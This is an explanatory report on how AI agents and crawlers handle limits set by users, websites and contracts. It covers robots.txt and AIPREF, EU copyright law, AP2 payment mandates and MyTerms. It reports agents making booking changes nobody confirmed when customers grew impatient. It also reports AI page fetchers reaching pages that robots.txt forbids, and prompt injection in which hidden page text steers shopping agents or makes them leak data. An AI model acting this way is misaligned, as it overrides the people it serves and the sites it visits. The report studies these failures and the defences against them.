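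Two recent studies suggest that such checks work where software can recognize a violation. *Concordat* (2026) tested customer-service agents that had to get an explicit yes before changing a booking. When customers were impatient, a standard agent broke the rule in 29 of 128 runs with Anthropic's Haiku and in 13 of 50 tasks with GPT-4.1. One customer, who had asked to downgrade a family's flights, told the agent to "just do it and stop asking", and the agent created a booking nobody had requested. An agent whose software enforced the rule never made an unconfirmed change. With cooperative customers, neither agent broke the rule.

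With Haiku, the enforced agent completed seven fewer runs than the standard agent, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. In 13 runs, only the standard agent succeeded. In 11 of those, the enforced agent had handed the customer to a human after repeated refusals, while the standard agent had broken the rule and made the change. The benchmark counted those 11 runs as successes for the standard agent because it didn't check for the violation, so part of the apparent drop in completed runs came from following the rule.

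*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports that four agents attempted, in between 3 and 24 percent of episodes, violations that software could catch. Software checks eliminated these violations for all four agents. But the rules also blocked 4 of 55 legitimate actions at first, and 1 of 55 after the researchers audited the rules. One of the mistakes concerned what counts as the endpoints of a trip, an ambiguity like the one in "under $200".

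Anthropic has also moved in this direction. It acknowledged that training alone isn't enough, at least in the short term, and built tools to help. In its tests, the tools blocked all the cases it had described.

The simplest safeguard for Ana's phone number would be to withhold it from the model until she approves its release. Wu and colleagues note that agents often get unrestricted access to their users' data, including data that a task doesn't need. A model can't type a number it has never received, even if the task is long or the website repeatedly prompts for it. This safeguard wouldn't help if the booking site already had her number on file, because the approval check applies only to data that passes through it.

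Ana would still have to answer another prompt to confirm that the rules match what she meant. But she would see it once per errand, before any website could press her for an answer, and she could reuse the rules on her next trip.

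## Do AI companies obey the signals that websites address to them?

Before AI companies sold agents, websites were already asking them to honour a machine-readable preference through robots.txt, a text file that lists the pages automated visitors should leave alone. Website operators write the file, not users, but AI companies' responses to it show on a very large scale how they treat preferences addressed to them. Andrews's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* reports on a 2026 survey of 11,100 popular landing pages by Zyte, a scraping company.

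Disobeying robots.txt is better evidence of how AI companies treat unenforced requests from outsiders than of how they treat limits set by their own users. A provider that ignores a website's request doesn't upset its customers, and may please them by fetching a page they wanted, but it could lose a customer if its agent ignores a spending cap.

### Three lines in a text file

Martijn Koster introduced robots.txt in 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) made it a standard in 2022. A news site might write:

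```
User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /archive/
Allow: /archive/free/
```

With these lines, the site's owner asks ExampleBot to stay out of the archive, except for the free section. When two rules match an address, the one with the longer path applies. Other crawlers have no restrictions here, because the owner named only ExampleBot.

Robots.txt is always at the same address, so a crawler can read it before anything else, but the file can't stop the crawler from downloading pages the site has disallowed. *Defining Machine Readability for Usage Preferences and Policy Expression* (Vaughan, 2026) points out that robots.txt also has no vocabulary for what a company may do with a page after fetching it. A site can use the file to ask a bot not to fetch an article, but it can't use it to tell the bot "index this but don't train on it".

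Search engines had a good reason to comply, since they need access to websites, and websites want the visitors that search engines send. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) summarizes an earlier study of more than 7,500 sites, which found that sites more often allowed well-known search crawlers and that this preference correlated with the search engines' market share. In the rule p × F + G > L, a search engine with a reputation for obeying has a large G.

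A crawler that collects training data sends websites far fewer visitors. According to TechnologyChecker's *We Analyzed robots.txt Across Cloudflare's Network* (2026), Anthropic's ClaudeBot crawled 20,583 pages for every visitor it sent back in the first quarter of 2026. The data comes from Cloudflare, which sells bot blocking, and referral counts can miss visitors who arrive without a referral label. Even so, the ratio helps explain why many publishers refuse these crawlers, so a developer that obeys their refusals gives up a lot of text for little goodwill.

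### Training crawlers and page fetchers

Academic studies of the large AI crawlers are fairly favourable. *Is Misinformation More Open?* summarizes one that found major AI crawlers generally respected robots.txt. Another study found moderate compliance among AI bots and attributed some violations to spoofing, where a bot uses another company's name. A server log records whatever name the visitor supplies, so an entry for "ClaudeBot" doesn't prove that Anthropic sent the request unless the investigator also checks something harder to fake, such as the network address.

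Compliance is worse among bots that fetch pages to answer a user's question. Relevant Audience's *TollBit finds 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached URLs robots.txt* reports that in the first half of 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT-User reached forbidden pages on about half of the European sites that had named it in robots.txt. Anthropic's Claude-User did so on 9 percent of sites in Europe and 26 percent in North America, and Perplexity-User on 13 and 26 percent, respectively. Not all crawlers comply either. ByteDance's Bytespider, which is not triggered by users, reached forbidden pages on about half of the European sites that named it.

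TollBit helps publishers charge AI companies for access, so it benefits if people think robots.txt doesn't work. Its percentages also count sites, not requests. A site where a bot fetched one forbidden page could count the same as a site where it fetched thousands, so the percentages don't measure what share of all fetches broke the rules. Nobody has explained the gap between Europe and North America. It might be due to regulation or to differences in how sites write their robots.txt files.

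The academic and commercial findings are compatible if companies treat the two kinds of bot differently, as the names ChatGPT-User, Claude-User and Perplexity-User suggest they do. A publisher that reads "AI crawlers respect robots.txt" could be wrong to assume its pages won't appear in a chatbot's answers.

Many people can't make good use of robots.txt. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), a study by researchers in San Diego and Chicago, surveyed 203 visual artists and compared robots.txt with blocking by services such as Cloudflare. Blocking is stronger, but few sites used it. In the University of California's account of the study, Patringenaru reports that artists who have access to such tools often don't know how to use them. The researchers also found that the tools didn't match what artists wanted, which was to "control how their content is used, not simply if it is accessible".

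### "The user asked for it"

Defenders of page fetchers argue that fetching a page for a user isn't crawling. If Ana opens an article in her browser, the browser doesn't check robots.txt, because a person has chosen the page. If she pastes the same address into a chatbot and asks for a summary, the chatbot's software fetches the page on her behalf, much as the browser would. On this view, robots.txt governs programs that browse the web on their own, so it doesn't apply to Ana's request.

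The argument has some support in how engineers use the terms. Vaughan, who works for the Common Crawl Foundation, says the agents that must read these signals are those acting "without real-time human direction". The public also has an interest in people being able to choose their own tools. A blind reader might need a model to describe a page, and another reader might need a translation. In *AI Preferences Signaling*, Badii et al. (November 2025) urged the people drafting new signals to consider how the signals affect users' access to information, not only their value to publishers.

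Publishers reply that an assistant's answer can replace a visit. At the April 2026 meeting of the IETF's group on AI preferences, participants cited data indicating that crawling for AI answers was displacing search traffic and sharply reducing visits to small publishers. They also complained of answers that damaged their reputations, such as "Frankenstein recipes" assembled from several sources. The IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) also record a worry that people could get around a site's robots.txt by pasting addresses into a model.

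The defence is convincing when Ana pastes a link to an article she chose. It is much weaker if she asks "which pushchair should I buy?" and the software picks 30 pages, reads them all and shows her a paragraph. She asked only for an answer, and the software chose the pages automatically, which is most of what a crawler does. The defence is weaker still if she tells an agent to check prices every hour while she sleeps. A browser agent shopping for her will usually be closer to these last two cases than to the pasted link.

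A website that receives a request labelled "ChatGPT-User" can't easily check whether a person was involved or asked for that page, so it has to trust OpenAI on both. Advertisers had the opposite complaint about Do Not Track, that they couldn't tell whether a user had really sent the refusal. The AI company decides which page requests count as a user's, and it gains access by classifying more requests that way.

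Some companies could check the publisher's preference even when a user supplies the content. EDRLab, an organization that works on digital publishing, gives Adobe's image generator Firefly as an example. Adobe sells Firefly to professionals as commercially safe, so it has a business reason to be cautious. A general-purpose assistant would probably lose users to competitors if it refused to summarize content they gave it.

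### A new vocabulary for AI

The IETF's AI Preferences group, known as AIPREF, is trying to add what robots.txt lacks. Its drafts separate fetching a page from using it. Illyes and Thomson (2026), in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, describe two ways for a site to attach a preference: a new line in robots.txt, or a header sent with the page itself. The line looks the same in both:

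`Content-Usage: train-ai=n, ai-use=n, search=y`

The September 2026 draft by Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, defines the three labels.

| Label | What it covers |
|---|---|
| `train-ai` | Changing the learned parameters of a generative model |
| `ai-use` | Giving the content to a generative model as input, unless the user provided it directly |
| `search` | Selecting pages and sending people to them, with links and short excerpts but no summaries |

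A recipe site that sent this line would be asking search engines to list its recipes, developers not to train on them, and assistants not to use them to answer questions. The search label overrides the other two, so a search company could still train a model on the recipes if it used the model and its output only for that kind of search.

If a site states no preference, the draft treats its preference as "unknown" and lets each recipient decide what to do. If a site sends conflicting preferences, the more restrictive one applies. This is the reverse of the rule for fetching, where a tie between Allow and Disallow goes to Allow.

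A small mistake in an AIPREF statement could leave a publisher unprotected. If a site writes `Train-AI=n` with capital letters, the software can't parse the statement and treats every preference in it as unknown. This hurts the publisher and helps the recipient, whereas malformed P3P codes helped the companies that sent them.

A usage preference in robots.txt applies only to pages that the file allows crawlers to fetch. Suppose a publisher disallows its whole site and also adds `train-ai=n`. If an assistant fetches an article anyway because a user asked, the preference doesn't cover that article. To cover it, the publisher would also need to send the header.

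### What the group could not agree on

AIPREF planned to finish around August 2025. That November, its chairs told an IETF meeting that a final call for consensus had failed and that they hadn't realized how strong the disagreements were. They moved the target to August 2026, which the group also missed.

The hardest question has been whether publishers should be able to refuse uses other than training. A June 2025 draft included a category for these uses, called "AI Inference". Open Future (2026), where one of the vocabulary's editors works, called the two positions on the category "irreconcilable". By August 2026, the draft by Keller and Thomson included only training and search. The category returned in September as "AI Use", with an exemption for content that a user provides directly.

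The group hasn't settled what "directly" means. If Ana pastes the text of a recipe into a chatbot, the exemption clearly applies. The draft leaves open whether it also applies when she pastes the link, so the dispute over page fetchers is now part of drafting the standard. In October 2026 a participant started a discussion on the IETF mailing list titled "Why are we protecting non-consensual AI 'user' usage?"

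Members have also disagreed about what should count as training. Some didn't want a refusal to cover spam filters and other simple classifiers. Others feared that a company would train a model for a harmless purpose and later use it to generate text. Attendees at the April meeting strongly preferred a broad definition. The September draft nevertheless covers only generative models, and states that none of its contents reflect consensus. Another dispute was over adding a catch-all category, which would cover unforeseen uses but might forbid some that no one objects to.

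Much of this resembles the dispute over "tracking", in which companies also wanted definitions that didn't affect their main business. AIPREF avoided one of the Do Not Track group's problems by leaving compliance out of its standard. The draft states explicitly that recipients can choose whether to follow a preference. But agreeing on definitions was still hard, presumably because everyone involved expects courts or regulators to give them force later.

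Publishers have more leverage than Do Not Track users had, because they can block bots, sell licences and sue. AI companies therefore have some reason to want a common signal, but publishers have less reason to accept a weak one.

As of early October 2026, neither AIPREF document had entered the IETF's final review, and nobody had deployed them beyond their authors' own demonstrations, according to Lumar's *AIPREF Content-Usage* (2026). In November the AIPREF chairs were asking members about another meeting in February 2027. AIPREF also has competitors. A vocabulary called Content Signals has similar labels, and Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* lists several other formats that publishers can use to opt out in Europe. A company may obey one format without checking for the others.

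### What European law requires

EU copyright law already gives some of these signals legal effect. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets companies, including AI developers, copy works for text and data mining (analysing them by computer) without permission, unless the rightsholder has expressly opted out in an appropriate way. For content on the public web, a machine-readable opt-out is one such way.

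The EU's AI Act also requires companies that put general-purpose models on the European market to have a policy for identifying and complying with these reservations, including through state-of-the-art technology. The accompanying code of practice is voluntary, but its signatories promise to use crawlers that respect robots.txt and any later version from the IETF that proves technically feasible, which could commit them in advance to following AIPREF's work. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) explains that its AI Office supervises all model providers, whether or not they signed the code, with effective enforcement powers from August 2026, just after TollBit's figures end.

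The Commission held a consultation on formats other than robots.txt, which closed in January 2026. It wants stakeholders to agree on a list of opt-out protocols that signatories must follow, and the law firm CMS reports that it will update the list at least every two years. One candidate, the TDM Reservation Protocol, records only whether the rightsholder reserves mining rights, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Vaughan thinks it works well because it is so narrow. Like Global Privacy Control, it can be simple because a law already defines what the signal means.

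Violations are harder to detect than with GPC, because nobody outside an AI company can watch it train a model. The Act partly addresses this by requiring providers to publish a summary of their training data, which should name their crawlers, give the dates of collection and list the top 10 percent of the domains they scraped. A large newspaper on the list can compare the dates with its old robots.txt files, but a small illustrator's site probably won't be listed.

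Robots.txt also covers only the site where it sits. If someone reposts the illustrator's drawing on a site that allows crawling, her robots.txt file doesn't apply to the copy. The Commission has been studying a registry that would use digital fingerprints to identify works wherever they appear.

European law is less clear about assistants that fetch pages to answer questions. The code's promise covers web crawlers, so a company can argue that it doesn't apply to its page fetcher because the fetcher isn't a crawler. The European Commission says it will examine whether existing law adequately covers AI answers that substitute for publishers' pages. It also points to case C-250/25, in which a court has asked the EU's Court of Justice about press publishers' rights against AI services and the scope of Article 4.

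## Can signed permissions and standard terms bind an agent?

Two newer approaches go further than a robots.txt file, which AI companies can choose to ignore. Access permissions and payment mandates limit what an agent can do, because another company's software rejects any request that exceeds them. MyTerms, a standard that the engineering association IEEE approved in November 2025, instead records what a company has agreed to do with a person's data, in a contract both sides sign. Permissions and mandates suit limits that someone can check before the agent acts, such as a maximum price. Promises about later conduct, such as not passing data on, belong in a contract because nobody can check them in advance.

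### Permissions that a server checks

OAuth is the system behind the screens where users approve an app's access to their calendar or contacts. Suppose Ana wants her agent to find out when she is free. The calendar company shows her the permissions the agent is requesting, called scopes, and she approves read-only access. The company then gives the agent a token, which is a string the agent must send with every request. If the agent tries to delete an appointment, the company's server refuses because the token covers only reading. This check happens outside the model, so it works even if the model misunderstood Ana, lost track of her instruction or was tricked.

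But the company that holds the data writes the scopes, so Ana can choose only from what it offers. An email service might have a scope for sending messages but none for sending messages only to her landlord. Wu and colleagues noted that agents often end up with data that a task doesn't need. A scope also doesn't limit what an agent does with data it has already read. And a browser agent may not need a scope at all if it works where Ana is logged in, because the website treats it as Ana and lets it do whatever she could.

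Payment tokens can be narrower. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the Agentic Commerce Protocol, whose tokens expire and are valid only for a particular amount, currency, merchant and checkout session. An agent with a $50 token for one shop can't spend $60 there or $50 somewhere else. It can still buy the wrong thing, since the token doesn't record what Ana asked for.

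### Who signs a payment mandate, and who checks it

Payment mandates add that record. Google introduced the best-documented version, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, dates from April 2026 and covers purchases that an agent makes while the user is away. Its designers assume that nobody can reliably stop prompt injection, in which text on a web page hijacks the model. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker.

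Suppose Ana wants canvas shoes for under $50, with no subscription and no sharing of her data. The price and the subscription would work like this:

1. The agent finds two suitable pairs and drafts two "open" mandates. One lists the acceptable products and shops, and the other sets the most it may pay.
2. A screen with no language model behind it, called the trusted surface, shows Ana these limits. She approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and goes to work.
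3. The shop sends the agent a signed basket containing shoes for $44 and delivery for $4.
4. The agent signs two "closed" mandates for that exact basket, using its own key.
5. The credential provider, such as Ana's digital wallet, compares the payment mandates. Because $48 is within her cap, it releases a payment token for this basket only.
6. The shop checks the basket against Ana's list of products, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to the basket. Both return signed receipts.

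| Document | Who signs it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Basket with prices | Shop | Shop, against the basket named in the mandate |
| Open mandates with Ana's limits | Ana's trusted surface, or the agent provider after she approves | Shop (products), wallet and payment processor (money) |
| Closed checkout mandate | Agent | Shop |
| Closed payment mandate | Agent | Wallet, payment processor and sometimes the card network |
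| Receipts | Shop and payment processor | Whoever settles a dispute |

If the basket came to $52, the wallet would have to refuse and send back an error receipt, and the agent would get no token. A separate error covers cases where the wallet or shop can't determine whether a purchase meets the limits. Either can then bring Ana back to approve it herself.

The cap applies to the total payment, so delivery counts towards it. This settles part of the ambiguity in "a hotel under $200", although a resort fee that Ana pays at the front desk would still escape the cap. In code, her limit is short:

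`{"type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "USD", "max": 4999}`

The figure is in cents. AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the page that defines this limit, requires a whole number of cents, but its example gives a maximum of 100.50. A developer who followed the example and wrote 49.99 would cap Ana's purchase at about 50 cents, and the wallet would refuse everything. Software that read 4999 as dollars would raise the cap to $4,999, which is a far worse mistake. These mistakes are easy to fix, but P3P showed that developers readily copy whatever example they find.

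AP2 has no specific rule for "no subscription", but its list of products excludes anything Ana didn't approve. If the shop adds a $2 trial membership to the basket, the basket no longer matches the list and the check fails. The new total of $50 would also fail the price check, by one cent. The token is valid for a single transaction, so the shop couldn't use it to charge her again next month.

But the shop itself checks the products, and only the price gets an outside check before payment. The wallet receives only a digital fingerprint of the basket, which protects Ana's privacy but means the wallet can't detect the membership. A dishonest shop could skip its check, and Ana would then have to dispute the charge. She would have good evidence, because the signed basket would contradict her signed list.

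Even that checker may not be independent. AP2 lets one company play several roles, or all of them. The company that built Ana's agent could also run the wallet and the trusted surface, and sign the open mandates with its own key after she taps "approve". The checks would still protect her from the model's mistakes, because ordinary code has to carry them out, but they would protect her much less from the company itself.

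### How a valid purchase can still be wrong

A signature proves that nobody changed the mandate after Ana approved it, but the agent drafted the mandate. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) catalogued 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight as high risk in at least one setup. They built a test system and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. Their main conclusion is that valid signatures don't ensure that a purchase reflects what the user wanted if someone has manipulated the information the agent relied on.

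For example, a seller could hide text on a product page to convince agents that its $49 shoes are the best available. The agent puts them on Ana's list, she approves the purchase, and it passes every check. The cap limits her loss to $49, but she still ends up with bad shoes. Aviv and colleagues also cite earlier tests of an AP2-style shopping agent in which malicious content changed its product rankings and made it leak user data, despite the signed mandates.

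The cap can also fail if the agent uses it twice. Suppose the agent signs for a $48 pair at each of two shops before either has replied. Each payment is under the cap, but they total $96. The specification forbids agents from doing this, but it is odd to rely on the agent here when the same specification treats agents as potential attackers. The documentation recommends that ordinary code guard the agent's signing key, and says that wallets and card networks "may" reject overlapping mandates, though requiring them to would be safer.

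Jiang and colleagues looked for gaps of this kind using Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols by searching for sequences of steps that break a rule. Across AP2 and three other payment protocols, they examined 86 cases, reproduced 46 known problems and found 40 new ones. Those totals don't show how AP2 compares with the others. In the common pattern, each step could be valid by itself while the whole transaction departed from what the user had authorized. They also tested small additions to the protocols that closed the gaps, so the problems look fixable.

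### Why payment companies are interested

The payments industry has better reasons to adopt mandates than websites had to adopt P3P. If an agent buys the wrong thing, someone has to cover the refund, and a signed mandate is evidence of who made the mistake. The related Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) describes the checkout mandate as something that "protects business" and the payment mandate as something that "protects funds". PayPal says AP2 also limits how much card data shops and agents have to handle.

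PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reported that more than 60 firms supported AP2 at its launch, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal. But almost a year later, Aviv and colleagues had to build their own test system because they could find no complete public deployment of it. A simpler protocol called x402, which lets software pay for online services as it requests them, had more than 75 million reported transactions in one 30-day period, according to Jiang and colleagues. So agents make many payments, but mostly without anything like Ana's signed list.

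Card companies don't yet routinely tell one another what a consumer authorized an agent to do. EMVCo, the body behind the standard for chip cards, is developing a way for them to share this information, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). Google has handed further work on AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for logging in. Visa, Mastercard and Ant International are trying to make the competing protocols work together (McConvey, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, 2026). Until shops support one of these protocols, an agent will often have to type a card number into an ordinary checkout page, where no mandate applies.

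### MyTerms turns a request into a contract

AP2 has no limits on what a shop does with Ana's data. Its payment limits cover amounts, budgets, payees, dates and similar matters, and its checkout limits cover products and shops. According to the documentation, companies may share the information in a mandate with others if they have suitable agreements, but such sharing is outside AP2's scope.

MyTerms deals with the data. IEEE (2026) published the standard, number 7012-2025, in January. It reverses the usual arrangement in which a website writes the terms and the visitor clicks "agree". The person offers the terms, and the company decides whether to accept them:

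1. Ana picks an agreement from a short public list kept by a neutral nonprofit, much as a photographer picks a Creative Commons licence. The default is the strictest setting.
2. Her software offers it to each company she deals with.
3. The company accepts, proposes one alternative from the same list, or declines.
4. If they agree, both sides' software signs, and each keeps an identical copy. If they don't, her software records the refusal.

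The strictest sample agreement, SD-BASE, lets a company use the data only to deliver the service. Added letters permit other uses: A for the company's own analytics, T for tracking, P for profiling, and S3P for sharing anonymized data with third parties. Anything an agreement doesn't mention is forbidden. Ana's terms also override the company's own privacy policy.

The standard covers AI agents as well as websites and apps, so Ana could offer the same terms to the company that runs her agent. That would matter because the company may see every errand she gives the agent.

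IEEE criticizes Global Privacy Control (GPC) as a request that websites "can obey or ignore at their discretion". This is wrong in California, where companies have paid millions for ignoring it. But a contract does have some advantages over GPC. It works in places without a privacy law, it can cover what a company does with its own records, and it gives Ana proof of what the company promised her. The company can't change her copy of the signed agreement, although it can rewrite its privacy policy without breaking a promise to anyone in particular.

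The contract itself reduces Ana's privacy. Both sides must record the date, time and location, and the parties' identifiers must include an IP address. If Ana used MyTerms everywhere, every site that accepted her terms would have a signed record of her visit.

### Negotiating in code

MyTerms restores a very small part of the automatic negotiation that P3P's designers dropped. In IEEE's example, a person prefers SD-BASE but would also accept SD-BASE-AT, which allows analytics and tracking. If the website responds by requesting only analytics, her software can accept without asking her, because she has already approved that use. If the website also requests profiling, the software rejects the request and the process ends.

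IEEE thinks that giving companies only one reply pushes them to make a reasonable request, since they don't know how much the person would accept. Whether it does depends on how much each kind of agreement earns. Suppose that 50 of every 100 visitors would accept tracking and 10 of those would also accept profiling. If tracking earns the site 2 cents per visitor, asking for it brings in $1.00. If tracking with profiling earns 5 cents, asking for both brings in only 50 cents, so the site does better by asking for tracking alone. At 12 cents, asking for both brings in $1.20, even though the other 90 visitors reach no agreement. The site also has less reason to compromise if people who reach no agreement stay anyway and click through its usual banner.

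The software needs these terms written in a precise language. IEEE recommends the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), which sorts actions into permissions, prohibitions and duties, together with the Data Privacy Vocabulary, which supplies standard names for purposes and kinds of data. In ODRL, the agreement SD-BASE-AT permits the company's own analytics and tracking, prohibits profiling and sharing, and obliges the company to deliver the service. Software can compare these terms more easily than P3P's rules because there are only a few fixed agreements to choose from.

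The samples still contain some of the old kinds of mistake. In the text introducing IEEE's table of agreements, a tick means that the company may do something and a circle means that it must. In the key below the table, a tick means "required" and a circle means "optional". SD-BASE has a circle for data portability, so a shop must let Ana take her data elsewhere under the first definition but not the second. The ODRL sample is also set to let permissions override conflicting prohibitions, which is a strange choice for a privacy agreement. The samples are illustrative rather than binding, but developers will probably copy them.

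A more basic problem is that the meaning of "no data sharing" is unclear. The sample definition of SD-BASE-AT prohibits sharing "any data" with third parties, so a shop that took it literally couldn't give Ana's address to a courier. A sensible court would presumably allow this as part of delivering the shoes, but software can't rely on a court's interpretation. The sample rules for P3P had the same problem with couriers in 2002.

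### Why would a company sign?

InfoQ's *MyTerms* (2026) reported on the standard's launch in London. The nonprofit Customer Commons, which coined the name MyTerms, keeps the sample agreements and is recruiting supporters. IEEE has a follow-up project (*Individual Defined Privacy Terms Roadmap*). There is little sign so far of companies accepting the terms. ProjectVRM (2025), which campaigns for MyTerms, conceded that the idea "hardly seems thinkable to the status quo", but added that people once said the same of the internet and email.

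The doubts about incentives seem well founded. A company that declines MyTerms risks no penalty, so p × F is zero in the rule p × F + G > L, and signing pays only if the gain G, such as extra customers, exceeds the lost revenue L. With few people offering the terms, G is close to zero. Signing also exposes the company to lawsuits it could have avoided. Under the standard, a company that declines can't bar people from free or public information, so a free website that declines may well keep the visitor.

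Shops have somewhat better reasons to sign than websites that live on advertising, because they earn money from selling goods and consent banners cost them money. One sample agreement lets people announce what they want to buy, on their own terms, and a shop might accept strict limits in return for hearing from someone ready to spend $50. AI agents could strengthen this incentive. If millions of people told their shopping agents to skip any shop that declined to sign, those shops would lose many sales.

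Companies would also be tempted to sign without complying, as they were with Internet Explorer's cookie filter. A signed MyTerms contract is harder to fake than `AMZN` because it names the company and makes a specific promise in legal language, but it doesn't guarantee that the company will keep the promise.

### What anyone can see at the checkout

In Ana's errand, her agent offers the shop SD-BASE and the shop signs. It then builds the $48 basket, the wallet approves the payment, and the shoes arrive. In March, the shop sells its customer list to a data broker.

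The wallet could check the price before any money moved because it had both the basket total, $48, and the cap, $49.99. It had no similar way to check what the shop would do with the data. When the shop signed, an honest shop would have looked the same as one that planned to sell the list. The contract recorded a promise about what the shop would do in March on computers that neither Ana nor her wallet can inspect.

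Adding a "no data sharing" limit to AP2 wouldn't change this. Developers may create new limits, but they must specify how to check each one, and before payment a wallet or shop could check only that a signed promise exists. AP2 treats any limit that the checker doesn't recognize as failed, whereas Internet Explorer ignored codes it didn't recognize. A shop that didn't support the new limit would therefore at least lose the sale, but a shop willing to sign a false promise would pass.

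If Ana finds out, the contract becomes useful because she could show a regulator or a court the signed terms instead of arguing about what a vague privacy policy meant. Finding out is hard, as it was with her phone number in the hotel booking, but she could give each shop a different email address and trace unwanted mail to the shop that shared it. Proving a loss may also be difficult, as it was for the Amazon customers who sued over P3P.

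A limit that software can check can sometimes replace a promise. The shop can't sell a phone number that the agent never gave it, and AP2 already does something similar for cards by giving the shop a single-use token instead of a reusable number. Collecting the shoes from a pickup point might also keep Ana's home address out of the shop's records. But the shop will always know that someone bought a pair of canvas shoes in her size, and she has to rely on its promise about that information.

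The table below rates each approach on the four tests from the start.

| Approach | Reason to adopt | Enforcer | Expressiveness | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access scopes, including payment tokens | Good: shops and agents handle less card data (PayPal) | Good: the payment processor must check that the token fits the purchase (AP2) | Poor: amount, merchant and expiry, but not what the user wanted (Jiang and colleagues) | Fair: an agent can misuse access it properly holds (Jiang and colleagues) |
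| Payment mandates | Fair: 60 firms backed the launch (PYMNTS), but there was no complete public deployment by August 2026 (Aviv and colleagues) | Good for price, weaker for products, which the shop checks itself (AP2) | Fair: price, products, shops and dates, but not data use (AP2) | Fair: a valid signature can cover a manipulated choice (Aviv and colleagues) |
| MyTerms | Poor: "hardly seems thinkable to the status quo" (ProjectVRM) | Poor: the user has a record to show regulators or a court, but must discover the breach (IEEE) | Fair: 13 sample agreements covering the main uses of data (IEEE) | Poor: the record contains the promise, not what the company later did (IEEE) |

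## Whose interests does the agent serve?

Payment caps and signed terms still leave an agent a lot of choice. Suppose Ana's agent may spend up to $50 on canvas shoes and finds two equally good pairs, one for $44 and one for $49. If the seller of the $49 pair pays the agent's provider a 5 percent commission, the provider earns $2.45 when the agent picks it. Ana pays $5 more than she needed to, but the purchase is within her cap and passes every check.

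### Strict agents, lenient agents and small sums

In *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy*, Pasquale and Carter (2025) try to predict how companies would respond if people had agents to refuse bad privacy terms for them. They start from a proposal by legal scholars Robin Bradley Kar and Xiaowei Yu that courts stop enforcing most online small print. Kar and Yu call this small print "pseudo-contract" because companies don't present it in a way that could produce a shared understanding. If courts agreed, a company would have to choose the terms it really wanted and present them plainly.

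Pasquale and Carter doubt that people would read even a few paragraphs. They expect people to leave the reading to an automated agent, which would briefly ask its user what she minds and then reject terms she would object to. They then set out ten moves and countermoves. The last column of the table shows which have supporting evidence and which are forecasts or proposals.

| Step | Move | Basis |
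|---|---|---|
| 1 | Consumers rely on what they know of their rights | Describes the present |
| 2 | Companies withhold a service until people accept long terms | Well documented; in one study they cite, 0.2 percent of software buyers opened the licence for even a second |
| 3 | Courts or legislatures stop enforcing pseudo-contracts | Proposal |
| 4 | Companies ask for the same things in short, plain language | Forecast |
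| 5 | Consumers let agents refuse for them | Forecast, though a 2019 system could already flag 80 percent of potentially unfair clauses |
| 6 | Companies build lenient agents and promote them widely | Forecast, by analogy with search engines |
| 7 | Consumers reject biased agents and governments regulate deceptive ones | Forecast and proposal |
| 8 | Companies buy the data back for small sums | Some evidence from surveys and behaviour |
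| 9 | Governments make companies pay 66 percent of the data's value | Proposal |
| 10 | Companies hire experts to value the data low | Forecast |

The later steps don't depend on the third. Courts still enforce a good deal of small print, and people already use agents, so a company could release a lenient agent now.

Pasquale and Carter support step 6 by comparing privacy agents to search engines, which once separated paid results clearly from unpaid ones, then made the two harder to tell apart as they learned what a good position on the page was worth. Companies that depend on data could do something similar with privacy agents. They might design an agent to collect data on the pretext of needing it to explain a site's terms, or to play down the risks in its explanations. App stores could rank such agents above strict ones. Pasquale and Carter also cite NetChoice, a trade association whose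 members include Google, Amazon and Meta, as proof that these companies can act together.

They give no example of a company doing this with a privacy agent. The closest case is probably "I don't care about cookies", a popular extension that often accepts cookies. Its success suggests that a lenient tool can beat stricter ones by being convenient, without a coordinated campaign.

For step 8, they imagine a banking app that offers a customer a small one-time discount for letting it track what she does in all her other apps. The deal may make sense for her, but once enough customers accept, the bank can learn a great deal about their lives and earn much more than it paid. The evidence that people sell their data this cheaply is mixed. In a 2020 survey that Pasquale and Carter cite, 39 percent liked the idea of companies paying them for data, but that doesn't show what price they would accept.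 In Cranor's shopping experiment, some people paid extra for privacy.

Step 9 is hard to apply because "value" can be measured in more than one way. Suppose a bank earns $10 million a year from the data of a million customers. The average is $10 each, so Ana's 66 percent share would be $6.60. But if she alone withdrew her data, the bank might lose a cent, and its expert could argue that her data is worth only that. Pasquale and Carter offer 66 percent only as a starting point and expect disputes over valuation. They consider agents a second-best solution because strong regulation of data collection might work better but is very unlikely at the federal level in the United States.

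### Companies on both sides of the purchase

Meta, which makes most of its money from advertising, launched a personal agent called Muse in the United States in September 2026. Muse can fill in forms, book travel, negotiate and shop. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the agent asks before it makes a purchase or sends an email, shows users a full record of what it has done, and pays with one-time card numbers. A second agent, Sentinel, has to approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Meta also promises that its advertising systems will not receive users' conversations with Muse or the data on the virtual machine where it runs. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* reports that, according to Meta, Muse contains no advertising.

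These promises are more specific than most websites', but the defaults are less generous. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta can use what people ask its models unless they turn this off. The experiments with cookie banners found that many people take whatever option requires no extra click.

Some of the protection also rests on policy alone. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* cites a WIRED report that Meta is technically able to look at users' Muse data but that its rules forbid it. Meta planned to add a version later in 2026 that encrypts everything with a key only the user holds. That protection would be harder for a change of policy to undo.

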